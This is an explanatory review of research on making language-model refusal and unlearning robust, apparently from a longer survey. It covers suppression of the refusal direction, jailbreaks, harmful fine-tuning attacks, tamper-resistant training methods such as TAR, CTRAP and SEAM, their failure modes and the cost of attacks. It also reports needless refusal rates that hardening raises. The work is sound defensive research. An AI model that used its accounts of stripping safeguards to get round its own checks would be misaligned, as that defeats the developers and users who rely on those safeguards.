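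Refusal can also rest on a small part of the model's internal activity. A direction is a fixed pattern across the model's activations, and later layers can use its strength as a signal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that suppressing one such direction stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) repeated the test on four models. Suppressing the refusal direction lowered refusal rates from 92–99% to 2–6%, while suppressing a random direction changed nothing.

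Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives separate directions for different sets of requests and breaks them down into finer features. But the extra features may not act as backups. When Coalson and Hong (2026) suppressed the strongest direction in four models in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, refusal collapsed. They also found that six jailbreaks all weakened this direction, by up to 83%, so the weakness matters even when attackers can only write prompts.

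### Losing refusal by accident

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports an early measurement of how benign fine-tuning affects refusal. Training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, raised its share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Llama 2's share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories.

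The amount of damage depends on the model and the data. In the 2024 experiments, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 23.4% of requests after training on summaries of conversations, but only 3.3% after training on maths problems. Google's Gemma 1.1 stayed below 3% on the same data. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning made three families of public models less safe and another, UltraMedical, safer. Some of this variation is noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could noticeably change measured safety, so a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence.

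Repeated fine-tuning weakens safety further. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), Llama 2's safety score fell from 91.4 to 24.9 after rounds of training on medicine, law, code, finance and science. Mixing safety examples into the rounds left the score at 50.9, and the paper's own method left it at 81.6. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 is also vulnerable, with refusal rates of only 60.5% to 65.5% after harmless fine-tuning.

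Whoever runs the fine-tuning can prevent much of this. In 2024, Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens of each answer. With the penalty, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers after training on summaries was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and its summaries were almost as good. A developer who hosts the fine-tuning can impose such a penalty, but one who releases the weights can't and has to strengthen the refusal beforehand.

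### Training under perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) teaches the model to refuse while an algorithm interferes with its activations. In the version from Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, each step begins with a search for the change δ to the activations a that makes a harmful answer most probable:

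minimise −log p(h | x; a + δ) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Training then adjusts the weights to make the refusal probable despite that change:

minimise −log p(r | x; a + δ) over the weights

One further term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and another keeps behaviour on harmless text stable. The limit ε keeps the interference small enough for the model to learn from. Because the search isn't modelled on any particular jailbreak, the training can also help against unfamiliar ones.

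On Llama 3, LAT combined with a related method cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 49% to 7%. Further ordinary refusal training alone cut it to 14%, so only part of the gain came from LAT. MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The training took nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, but finished within 12 hours on one chip.

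Later tests were less favourable. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a LAT version of Llama 3 scored 60.4% on school maths problems, against 75.4% for the original. When they suppressed the refusal direction, the LAT version complied with 91.0% of harmful requests, almost the same as the original's 92.5%. Small perturbations during training evidently hadn't prepared it to lose the refusal direction entirely.

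### Making the model rebuild its refusal

Xie and colleagues therefore disabled the refusal signal during training. Their method, DeepRefusal, finds the direction once at the start. At each step it picks about half the layers at random, and within those about half the token positions, and switches the signal off there. The loss is

L = −0.2 · log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ; signal partly off) − 0.8 · log p(y | x; signal partly off)

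The first term trains the model to switch to a refusal when its answer starts with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text. The second trains it on the desired answer y to an ordinary prompt.

When the signal was suppressed, Llama 3 complied with 92.5% of harmful requests without DeepRefusal and 0.2% with it, or 3.3% in a second set of results. Llama 2 still complied with 36.9% of harmful requests with DeepRefusal. Llama 3's MMLU score hardly changed, but its conversation rating fell from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10.

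The main drawback is that the model refuses more harmless requests. Xie and colleagues tried several probabilities of disabling the signal, from 0 (never) to 1 (everywhere). Under suppression, the model still complied with 73.5% of harmful requests at a probability of 0.3, but with only 3.3% at 0.5. Over the full range, refusals on a test of harmless requests rose from 20.0% to 49.5%. They chose 0.5, where the model refused 28.5% of the harmless requests.

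A model trained this way might just move its refusal to one new direction, which someone could suppress in turn. Coalson and Hong train in up to ten rounds to prevent this. Each round finds the current refusal direction, disables it along with all the earlier ones, and minimises

L = −log p(r | x; all known signals off) + λ · D

where D measures how far the model's predictions on harmless requests have drifted from the original's. When they suppressed all ten directions in the finished Llama 3 model, it complied with 1% of harmful requests. A version that had disabled only the newest direction in each round complied with 97%.

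Hiding the refusal signal seems to help less than rebuilding it. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) edits the weights to make the refusal direction harder to find. This edit improved refusal after an attack by 2.2 points on Llama 3 and 14.7 points on Gemma 2, but Gemma 2 lost more capability than Llama 3.

### Spreading refusal over more of the answer

The first term of DeepRefusal's loss comes from the 2024 work by Qi and colleagues, who used it without disabling anything:

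L = −log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)

In half of the examples k is 0, and in the rest it ranges from 1 to 100, so the model practises stopping partway through a harmful answer. Training on only 256 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary instructions, reduced Llama 2's harmful completions after a ten-token harmful opening from 51.5% to 2.9%. Its win rate against a reference model on general answer quality fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The trained model also lost less safety in benign fine-tuning, but malicious fine-tuning still worked. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gets a similar effect from staged preference training, which suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens.

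Training a model to refuse later in its answer doesn't necessarily spread refusal across its activations. After Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 on these recovery examples, it complied after only 3.0% of harmful openings, but it complied with 77.7% of requests once they suppressed the refusal direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried to fix this by using the ordinary supervised loss to train on longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. The weight edit that had cut Llama 2's refusal rate to 20.7% left the retrained version's at 92.7%. Even before any attack, the retraining lowered MMLU scores by about one point and made answers longer. The evaluation didn't measure how often the model refused needlessly, which is an important gap.

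### Comparing the costs

These studies used different harmless requests, so their costs aren't directly comparable. Coalson and Hong tested several methods on the same five models from 2023 and 2024. These are averages over the five:

| Training | Jailbreak success | Needless refusals | General accuracy | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.4% | 7.6% | 63.4% | 6.6 |
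| Recovery examples | 11.1% | 41.2% | 55.4% | 4.9 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 38.8% | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 40.4% | 62.8% | 5.8 |
| Repeated rounds | 1.6% | 20.4% | 62.9% | 6.3 |

The test for needless refusals used only 50 harmless requests per model, all worded to resemble harmful ones. With every method, the models still answered at least 94% of everyday instructions on average. Coalson and Hong also used 200 other requests from the same collection to train models with their own method, which probably makes it look better than it is. Even so, a developer should expect hardening to annoy some legitimate users, especially those working on sensitive subjects, and should test with requests from those users.

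The jailbreaks in this comparison used only prompts, and Xie and colleagues explicitly excluded fine-tuning from their study. Resistance to jailbreak prompts is weak evidence of resistance to fine-tuning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) broke several hardened models by tampering with them.

### What refusal adds to knowledge removal

One run of refusal training can cover fraud, harassment, disinformation and other harms that need no rare knowledge. Coalson and Hong used 5,000 harmful requests on diverse topics, whereas the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested targeted only biology. Refusal can also depend on the purpose of a request. A model can explain how phishing works to someone who wants to recognise it, but decline to write a phishing message. It can also decline to work with dangerous material that a user pastes into the prompt.

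Refusal training also protects against people who use the model unmodified, as most users do. On the 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 without refusal training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and the chat version gave none. On a hosted service, ordinary refusal training plus resistance to jailbreaks may be enough until someone fine-tunes the model. Openly released models are much harder to protect. Russinovich (2026) notes in *Fool's Gold* that edited copies without refusals appear within days of nearly every popular model's release, so anyone who wants one can download it.

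## Training a model so that its safeguards are hard to undo

Refusal training and unlearning change how a model behaves at release. Their losses don't measure how it behaves after someone trains it further, so it isn't surprising that further training undoes the change. A tamper-resistant objective includes the effects of that later training in the loss.

Zloczower and colleagues use the name anchoring for defences that stop harmful training from taking hold, and self-destruction for those that let it ruin the model. The fifteen defences in their survey come down to four loss templates. Each one builds on an ordinary alignment loss:

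L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L_s is the loss on refusing harmful requests, and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. The templates also use L_h, the loss on harmful answers, which the attacker wants to reduce. The developer can't know what data the attacker will use, so D_h, a set of harmful examples the developer collects, stands in for it.

### Holding the model in place

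One template aims for stability under bounded changes:

L = max L_align(θ + δ) over δ in Δ, plus λ · L_c(θ)

δ is a change to the weights or activations, and Δ is the set of changes the developer allows for, usually everything up to some size. The "max" picks the most damaging of them, so a low loss means that the model stays safe across a whole neighbourhood. The last term keeps the unchanged model useful, and λ sets how much that counts.

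Latent adversarial training has much the same form, but here a change to the model's activations stands in for the effect of fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on its own safety examples, so Vaccine, a method from 2024, trains the model to refuse while shifting those activations in a harmful direction. LoX extends the change that safety training made to the weights, along the main directions of that change, without any further training.

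Another template removes harmful information from the activations:

L = L_align(θ) − β · L_h(θ) + α · R(θ; D_h)

The term −β · L_h applies gradient ascent to harmful answers, as in the gradient-difference method of unlearning. R penalises any useful structure in the activations on harmful text, and α and β are weights. In RepNoise (2024), R is a distance between those activations and random noise. RMU maps all harmful text to one fixed vector, whereas RepNoise is meant to make the activations look like random draws. If it succeeds, the activations should contain little that an attacker's training can use.

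But training can also build new activations. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a RepNoise version of Llama 2 on 500 harmful examples. The attacker's loss started higher than on an undefended model, but the difference had disappeared after about 400 steps.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

The look-ahead template simulates a future attack during training:

L = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

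θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack, and R is low when they have whatever property the developer wants. Booster, a simple example, simulates one step of harmful training and penalises the drop in L_h that the step achieves.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated much longer attacks. Their method is called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They assumed an attacker who has the weights but a limited computing budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. They excluded anyone willing to spend a large fraction of the cost of pretraining, since that person could simply train an unprotected model. They also left out jailbreak prompts. TAR works like this:

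1. Install an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, the developer trains the model to turn each token of forget-set text into a random vector assigned to that token. For refusal, the developer starts from a model that already has refusal training.
2. Run the inner loop. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps.
3. At regular points along those 64 steps, for example every fourth, compute a tamper-resistance loss L_TR on a separate batch of examples. Each point counts as a finished attack of that length, so a single run provides many attacks.
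4. Compute the retain loss on the original weights. It is the next-token loss on harmless text plus RMU's retain term, ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖², where h₀ now comes from the model in step 1.
5. Make the outer update, discard the attacked copy and go back to step 2:

θ ← θ − η · (λ_TR · g_TR + λ_retain · g_retain)

g_TR and g_retain are the gradients of the two losses, η is the step size, and the two λs are weights. The exact g_TR would have to account for how a change in the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack, which takes far too much computation in a large model. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it to the original weights as if the attack had merely added a constant.

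A toy model with a single weight shows one outer step. Suppose the attacker's loss is (θ − 3)²/2, so the model has the full harmful skill at θ = 3. Let L_TR be θ²/2, which is lowest at 0. The safeguarded model starts at θ = 1, so let the retain loss be (θ − 1)²/2. The simulated attack takes two steps of size 0.1:

1 → 1.2 → 1.38

At 1.38, L_TR is 0.95 and its gradient is 1.38. The retain gradient is 0, because the original weight hasn't moved yet. With η = 0.1, λ_TR = 4 and λ_retain = 1, the outer update gives

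θ = 1 − 0.1 × (4 × 1.38 + 1 × 0) = 0.448

The exact gradient would have been 1.38 × 0.81, because each of the two attack steps shrinks any change in the starting point by a tenth. TAR's shortcut leaves out the factor of 0.81.

The same two-step attack now ends at 0.93, where L_TR is only 0.44. The retain loss has risen from 0 to 0.15, so its gradient will oppose the next update. An attacker now needs five steps instead of two to pass 1.38. If the outer loop continues until the gradients of the two losses balance, θ settles near −0.30 and the attacker needs seven steps.

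This toy model can only move farther from the attacker's goal. A real network has billions of weights, so it may also reach a region where the attacker's loss is nearly flat. That seems to have happened in one 1,000-step attack on a TAR model. The attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7, whereas the attack on an ordinary unlearned model succeeded in under 20 steps.

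### Different losses for knowledge and refusal

The obvious choice for L_TR is −L_h, which rewards a high attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, after which the simulated attacker quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge they therefore used negative entropy:

L_TR = Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

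Negative entropy is lowest when the model assigns every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give −0.17, and four equal probabilities give −1.39. If the predictions are still spread evenly after an attack, the model has learned nothing from it. Negative entropy also has a lower bound, unlike −L_h. With this loss, TAR eventually held back the simulated attacker at every step of the inner loop.

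For refusal, the developer wants the attacked model to keep refusing, so random output would be a poor goal. The simulated attack trains on harmful answers, and L_TR is the DPO loss on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. This loss is low if the attacked copy still favors the refusal.

### What TAR achieved in 2024

All the original results are for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. In the biology experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 fine-tuning attacks, each 500 steps long by default, and averaged the resulting WMDP-Bio scores.

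| Version | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack | MMLU outside biology, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| Initial safeguard only | 27.3% | 61.6% | 59.7% |
| TAR without the initial safeguard | 47.3% | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Evidently, the initial safeguard lowers the score at release, and the simulated attacks keep it low afterwards. The training also reduced general knowledge by 12.6 points, far more than RMU did. Reducing λ_TR from 4 to 1 recovered most of that loss, bringing MMLU to 62.5%, but raised the score after attack to 39.9%.

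The refusal results were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, succeeded on average 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary refusal-trained model. Before any attack, TAR scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversation, while the ordinary model scored 8.1. For most developers, the added protection isn't worth giving every user a worse model, because most of the jailbreaks still succeed.

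Refusal may well be harder to protect than knowledge, but comparing the two experiments doesn't settle the question because they also differed in effort. The refusal version had 100 outer updates instead of 750, and a λ_TR of 0.1 instead of 4.

TAR's protection also depended on which attacks were included in its training. One kind of attack broke an early version, raising its WMDP-Bio score to 58.7%. When the team added a 64-step version of that attack to the inner loop, the score after the full attack fell to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%. This shows that developers can fix a known weakness by training against it, but also that TAR didn't resist this attack without that training. The final version was still vulnerable to attacks that used low-rank adapters or unusual learning rates.

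Longer rehearsals gave longer protection in tests with 8, 16, 32 and 64 inner steps, and 64 steps were enough to resist attacks several times that length. When a 1,000-step attack was run five times with only the order of the data changed, the protection held for about 500 steps each time and then became unpredictable.

Ordinary fine-tuning still worked. Training the biology version on economics text raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But Tamirisa and colleagues noticed that when TAR resisted an attack, the model's general accuracy often collapsed. They accept this outcome for an attacker, but warn that an honest user whose data contains some forget-set material could also end up with a poor model.

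### Models that break under harmful training

That collapse was a side effect in TAR, but self-destructing models are designed to collapse. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SDD* that a developer only needs the model to avoid giving harmful answers, not to refuse, and that a model that can no longer follow any instructions meets that standard.

CTRAP uses the look-ahead template with a different R. It simulates one harmful step and then trains the resulting weights to produce a single fixed word, "error", whatever the conversation:

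L = L_align(θ) − λ · log p("error" | any context; θ′), where θ′ = θ − α · ∇L_h(θ)

Here α is the size of the simulated step. The released model behaves normally because the collapse loss applies only to θ′. Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for hosted fine-tuning, so they assumed an attacker who controls only the data. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2, a 2024 model, on 500 harmful examples, a classifier judged 65.5% of its answers harmful without CTRAP and 11.3% with it. After benign fine-tuning, models with CTRAP scored the same on school maths as undefended models, on average over three models.

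But the simulated step has to resemble the real ones. In a separate test with 100 harmful examples, 2.2% of answers were harmful with α = 0.1, compared with 12.2% with α = 0.01 and 10.8% with α = 0.5.

The last template doesn't simulate an attack at all. It adds a term that couples harmful progress to general damage:

L = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

D_c is a set of ordinary examples. In SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, the coupling term is

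L_couple = β · cos(g_h, g_c)

where g_h and g_c are the gradients of the harmful loss and the ordinary loss. A small harmful training step of size η changes the ordinary loss by about

−η · ‖g_h‖ · ‖g_c‖ · cos(g_h, g_c)

Suppose the gradients have lengths 2 and 1, and η is 0.1. If the cosine is 0.5, the harmful step lowers the ordinary loss by 0.1, so the attacker's model improves at both harmful and ordinary tasks. If SEAM has changed the cosine to −0.5, the same step raises the ordinary loss by 0.1.

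Minimising the cosine similarity between gradients normally requires second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for a large model. SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients at two nearby sets of weights. It also raises the model's loss on harmful data, so that an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and does more damage to the model. To keep the released model stable, SEAM also trains it to refuse harmful requests.

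Wang and colleagues attacked a SEAM version of Llama 2 by fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. Before the attack, the model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original Llama 2. After the attack with the highest learning rate, its average fell below 30%, which is close to random guessing on some of the tests. When they removed the coupling term, attacks barely changed general ability, so the coupling seems to cause the collapse.

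Wang and colleagues count an attack on SEAM as successful if it leaves the model with a harmfulness rating above 10% and a general score above 30%. They report that none of their main attacks achieved both. In a further experiment, where the attacker's data covered different kinds of harm from the developer's, one attack succeeded. It was the mildest, and it left a harmfulness rating of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. The undefended model's harmfulness rating was 27.1%, so SEAM still helped, but the model did not self-destruct. Mild attacks are a natural weak point for self-destruction because they may do too little damage to make the model useless. Wang and colleagues tested a few attacks that also try to preserve general ability, and leave stronger ones to future work.

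SDD uses ordinary supervised training to teach a model to respond to each harmful question with a fluent answer about something else. For example, the response to a question about how to kill someone might be instructions for making coffee. An attacker who later trains the model to answer that question has to make the coffee instructions less probable. Chen and colleagues expect this to damage the model's general ability to write good answers.

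That last step is doubtful. A model could stop giving coffee instructions to people who ask about murder and still give them to people who ask about coffee. Chen and colleagues prove that harmful fine-tuning can reduce general accuracy, but only for a simplified linear model under suitable conditions, and they don't show that SDD creates those conditions in a real network. But SDD makes the fewest assumptions about the attacker, who may have the weights and use any data and any loss. It also takes little compute and needs no simulated attack.

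### Sealing off skills the model has not learned

Most of these methods protect safeguards on capabilities the model already has. When a developer has filtered the training data, an attacker will instead try to teach the model something new. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case.

They first tested whether ordinary unlearning would help. They used Qwen3.5-2B, a small 2026 model that had never seen certain facts about invented authors. They applied unlearning methods to it and then taught it the facts. When the method was RMU, this teaching raised a score for how much of each answer the model could reproduce from 3% to 26%. As in *DETER*, a low score at release gave little protection.

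Their method, gradient-sealed unlearning (GSU), acts on gates, the units in each layer that control how much of a signal passes through. A gate receives a number u and applies the function u · σ(u), where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. During training, the gradient that reaches the gate's weights is proportional to the slope of that function at u:

σ(u) + u · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u))

The slope is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.05 at u = −4 and about −0.001 at u = −9. A gate that receives a very negative number therefore barely learns. GSU tries to put the gates that the attacker's training would use into that state, in three stages:

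1. Expose: briefly fine-tune a throwaway copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject.
2. Localise: find the gates where u rose most. In the main analyses these were 5% of the gates in each of two to four layers.
3. Seal: return to the original weights and minimise L = L_sup + λ_s · L_seal + λ_r · L_retain.

L_sup suppresses forbidden answers, as in ordinary unlearning, and L_retain preserves ordinary ones. The new term is

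L_seal = average of max(0, u − τ)² over the chosen gates

where τ is a negative threshold such as −4. A gate at u = −1 adds 9 to the average, and a gate at or below −4 adds nothing.

The results for GSU are mixed. Li and colleagues recorded the highest forbidden score an attacker reached while keeping at least 90% of the model's general ability. GSU cut this score from 50.1% to 27.9% for a Llama model with 1 billion weights. It made almost no difference for Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model they tested (98.4% with GSU, 98.5% without). For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the score rose from 53.7% to 86.2%, probably because the defended model kept its general ability for longer while the attacker trained it.

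In these tests, the attacker and the developer used different facts about the same authors. When the developer had the attacker's exact data, GSU did help the largest model, cutting its score midway through the attack from 90.9% to 45.1%. GSU therefore depends heavily on how well the developer can guess what the attacker will teach.

An attack can also partly reverse the sealing. On Qwen3.5-2B, GSU lowered the average size of the slope at the chosen gates from 0.40 to 0.31, but an attack of only 130 updates brought it back to 0.37. Sealing also added very little on WMDP-Bio, where the model already had the knowledge. After 125 updates, GSU held the score to 34.1%, compared with 34.8% for RMU.

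### A finite rehearsal and an open-ended attack

The same objection applies to all of these methods. A developer can only minimise a loss that a computer can evaluate, so the attack simulated in that loss must be limited to a maximum size of change, a set number of steps, a dataset or the gradient at one point. The real attacker acts after training and is bound by none of these limits, so they can move the model outside the region that the developer prepared.

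| Method | Attack that the loss prepares for | Attack outside that preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Shifts in activations up to a set size | Larger shifts |
| RepNoise | Training that relies on the activations present at release | Training long enough to build new ones |
| TAR | 64 steps from a chosen set of attacks | Longer or unfamiliar attacks |
| CTRAP | One step on data like the developer's | Later steps in new directions |
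| SEAM | The harmful gradient near the released weights | Gradients further along the attack |
| SDD | Training that must undo the unrelated answers | Training that undoes them without wider damage |
| GSU | Data that uses the chosen gates | Data that uses other gates |

In the toy model, seven steps are better for the defender than two, but each extra step brings θ closer to 3, and the attacker can take an eighth. The work needed to undo a real model's safeguards also has an upper limit, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could retrain the network from scratch.

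A longer attack may also defeat self-destruction, even though more harmful fine-tuning should do more damage to the model. The developer trained the harmful and ordinary gradients to oppose each other only for weights close to the released ones. As fine-tuning moves the weights further away, both gradients change and may stop conflicting.

Protection can last well beyond the length of the rehearsed attack. TAR rehearsed 64 steps and usually resisted 500. But measurements of how far protection extends haven't been encouraging so far. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences resist thousands of harmful examples or more, while outside testers have found that the best resist several hundred steps. When Zloczower and colleagues trained for longer, every defended model they tested became more harmful than it had been at release.

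### When delay and cost are enough

Defenders can reply that a safeguard can be worth adding even if attackers can eventually remove it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and say the practical aim is to make this "sufficiently onerous". Tamirisa and colleagues likewise describe TAR as raising an attacker's initial costs and recommend it only as a supplement to other measures.

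Cost deters an attacker when

C > min(V, A)

C is the total cost of the cheapest attack that works, V is what the resulting model is worth to the attacker, and A is the cost of getting the same help another way. The reply therefore holds only under fairly demanding conditions.

C has to be large in money, time or skill, and requiring more training steps is a poor way to raise it. At the prices of the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance*, 500 steps on a model of similar size would cost less than ten dollars, and trying 26 different attacks of that length would cost perhaps two hundred dollars. A defence would be more effective if it made attackers collect scarce data or hire someone who understands why their training runs keep failing.

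C also refers to the cheapest attack that works, so an average over many attacks is the wrong figure. An attacker who tries 26 recipes keeps only the best result. Developers who want to claim deterrence should report the most successful attack at each budget.

Tamper resistance also depends on the attacker having no easy alternative. If someone else has released an equally capable unprotected model, the attacker will use that one, and any drawbacks of the defence will only make the protected model less attractive to honest users. Tamper resistance therefore matters most for a model that is clearly ahead of other open-weight models in some dangerous subject, and only until they catch up.

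Once someone shares a model with its safeguards removed, anyone can download it. The defence therefore has to deter the most determined person who would share one, unless hosting sites find and remove such copies quickly. Delaying attackers by a few weeks helps if somebody uses the time, for instance to prepare defences against the misuse, but the released weights will be just as vulnerable afterwards.

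These conditions are hard to meet for open weights but much easier to meet on a hosted service, where the provider sets the number of steps and the learning rate and so can limit how much an attacker trains the model. A defence that lasts 500 steps can be enough if the provider stops training at 300. The provider would need to count a customer's training steps across all jobs, since several short runs can add up to a long one.

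Accidental damage is also easier to manage than deliberate tampering. A company that adapts a model to its own documents will normally stop fine-tuning once the model does the job, rather than continue until refusal fails, so even modest tamper resistance could preserve the safeguards. Anchoring suits this case better than self-destruction, because a few harmful examples in a customer's data shouldn't destroy the customer's model.

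## Putting the layers together in training

Researchers mostly test safeguards one at a time. A developer who wants several has to train them into the same weights, where each new step can damage what earlier steps achieved. A workable order is:

1. Remove the dangerous knowledge, by filtering the pretraining data if possible and by unlearning otherwise.
2. Train the model to refuse.
3. Add the tamper-resistant objective.
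4. Retest every earlier layer, both before and after compressing the model for release.

Filtering has to come first because it acts on the pretraining data. The tamper-resistant objective comes late because it protects safeguards added earlier. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR needs an initial safeguard for the model to be safe before any attack.

The right place for unlearning is much less certain. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text revived the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed. Refusal training is also fine-tuning and includes many harmless instructions, so it could plausibly do the same. A developer who applies unlearning before refusal training should therefore expect to repeat it afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues used the opposite order, applying unlearning to a chat version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to refuse.

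Several pairs of steps have some evidence behind them, mostly from small models or models from 2024. The order as a whole is conjecture.

### How a later step damages an earlier one

SEAM deliberately makes the gradients of harmful and ordinary training oppose each other. The same conflict can arise by accident between two safeguards. Training a new safeguard also strengthens the old one if the cosine between their gradients is positive, but if the cosine is negative, each step weakens the old one slightly, and thousands of steps can undo most of it.

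Retain sets are the usual protection against side effects, but many contain only harmless text, so they keep the model useful and do little to preserve its other safeguards. TAR's retain loss is one example, since nothing in the biology version's loss rewards the model for continuing to refuse.

Even the version of TAR that is meant to protect refusal can weaken it. After Kuo and colleagues trained that version into Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, it complied with 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench without any attack, up from 7%. On two other sets of harmful requests, compliance fell from 13% to 5% and from 5% to 4%, so a developer who used only one of those sets would have missed the problem. The model's MMLU score also dropped from 68.0% to 47.4%.

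The obvious remedy is to keep the earlier losses in the later objective:

L = L_new + μ₁ · L_removal + μ₂ · L_refusal

where μ₁ and μ₂ set how much the older safeguards count. Keeping refusals in the retain set, as the developers of circuit breaking did, is a simple version of this. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) goes further and trains refusal and unlearning together. Its unlearning loss is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is DPO with the preferred answer left out. If r is the probability of a harmful answer divided by its probability before training, the loss simplifies to

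L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

With β = 1, the loss is 1.39 at the start, 0.19 when the harmful answer is a tenth as likely, and 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Making the answer even less likely barely lowers the loss, so NPO avoids the runaway training that makes plain gradient ascent destructive.

Even NPO can change a model's behavior on subjects it wasn't aimed at. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make two 2024 models stop refusing in one domain, then measured refusal in six others. When they targeted general safety requests in Mistral 7B, refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 67% to 10%, and refusals on a test of religious bias fell from 96.5% to 39.5%. The model's MMLU score fell by only about one point. Adding refusals from the affected domains to the retain set fully restored the cybersecurity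 figure, but the bias figure recovered only to 56.5%. The effect tended to be larger between domains that produced similar activations in an early layer of the model.

Mushtaq and colleagues show that a narrow forget set can have wide effects on refusal, and that MMLU won't reveal them. They deliberately unlearned refusals, so their result doesn't show that unlearning facts about biology would do the same damage. After any unlearning step, a developer should still measure refusal in every domain that matters, including those that seem unrelated.

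Later training doesn't always undo safety training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), the gains from safety training survived a later round of training for helpfulness. The suggested reason is that safe and helpful behaviour overlap when a model acts as an agent, so the gradients for safety and helpfulness would rarely conflict.

### Refusal training on a filtered model

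A model that has never seen a subject might be bad at recognising, and therefore refusing, requests about it. Earlier studies found something similar with toxic text. Models that saw less of it in pretraining were harder to train to respond to it properly.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They pretrained models with 1.8 billion weights on filtered data, then trained them to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary ones. A model pretrained with individual medical tokens hidden refused new health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more ordinary questions. But a model pretrained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

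Rathi and Radford think that refusal training on a filtered model mostly teaches it to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That is easier than recognising toxicity, which usually consists of familiar words in a bad context. But a developer may not be able to set different refusal rules for two subjects that were both filtered out, because simple classifiers trained on the filtered models' activations had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

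This result is a concern for anyone planning to copy *Deep Ignorance*, which removed whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models no instruction or refusal training, so we don't know whether such training would have made them refuse too much. Their filter removed a much smaller share of the data than a filter for all of medicine, which may make excessive refusal less likely.

Developers can also start refusal training during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) combines filtering with rewritten versions of harmful text, example refusals and tags that mark harmful passages. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) introduced similar measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run, and found that starting partway through gave the safest models in normal use.

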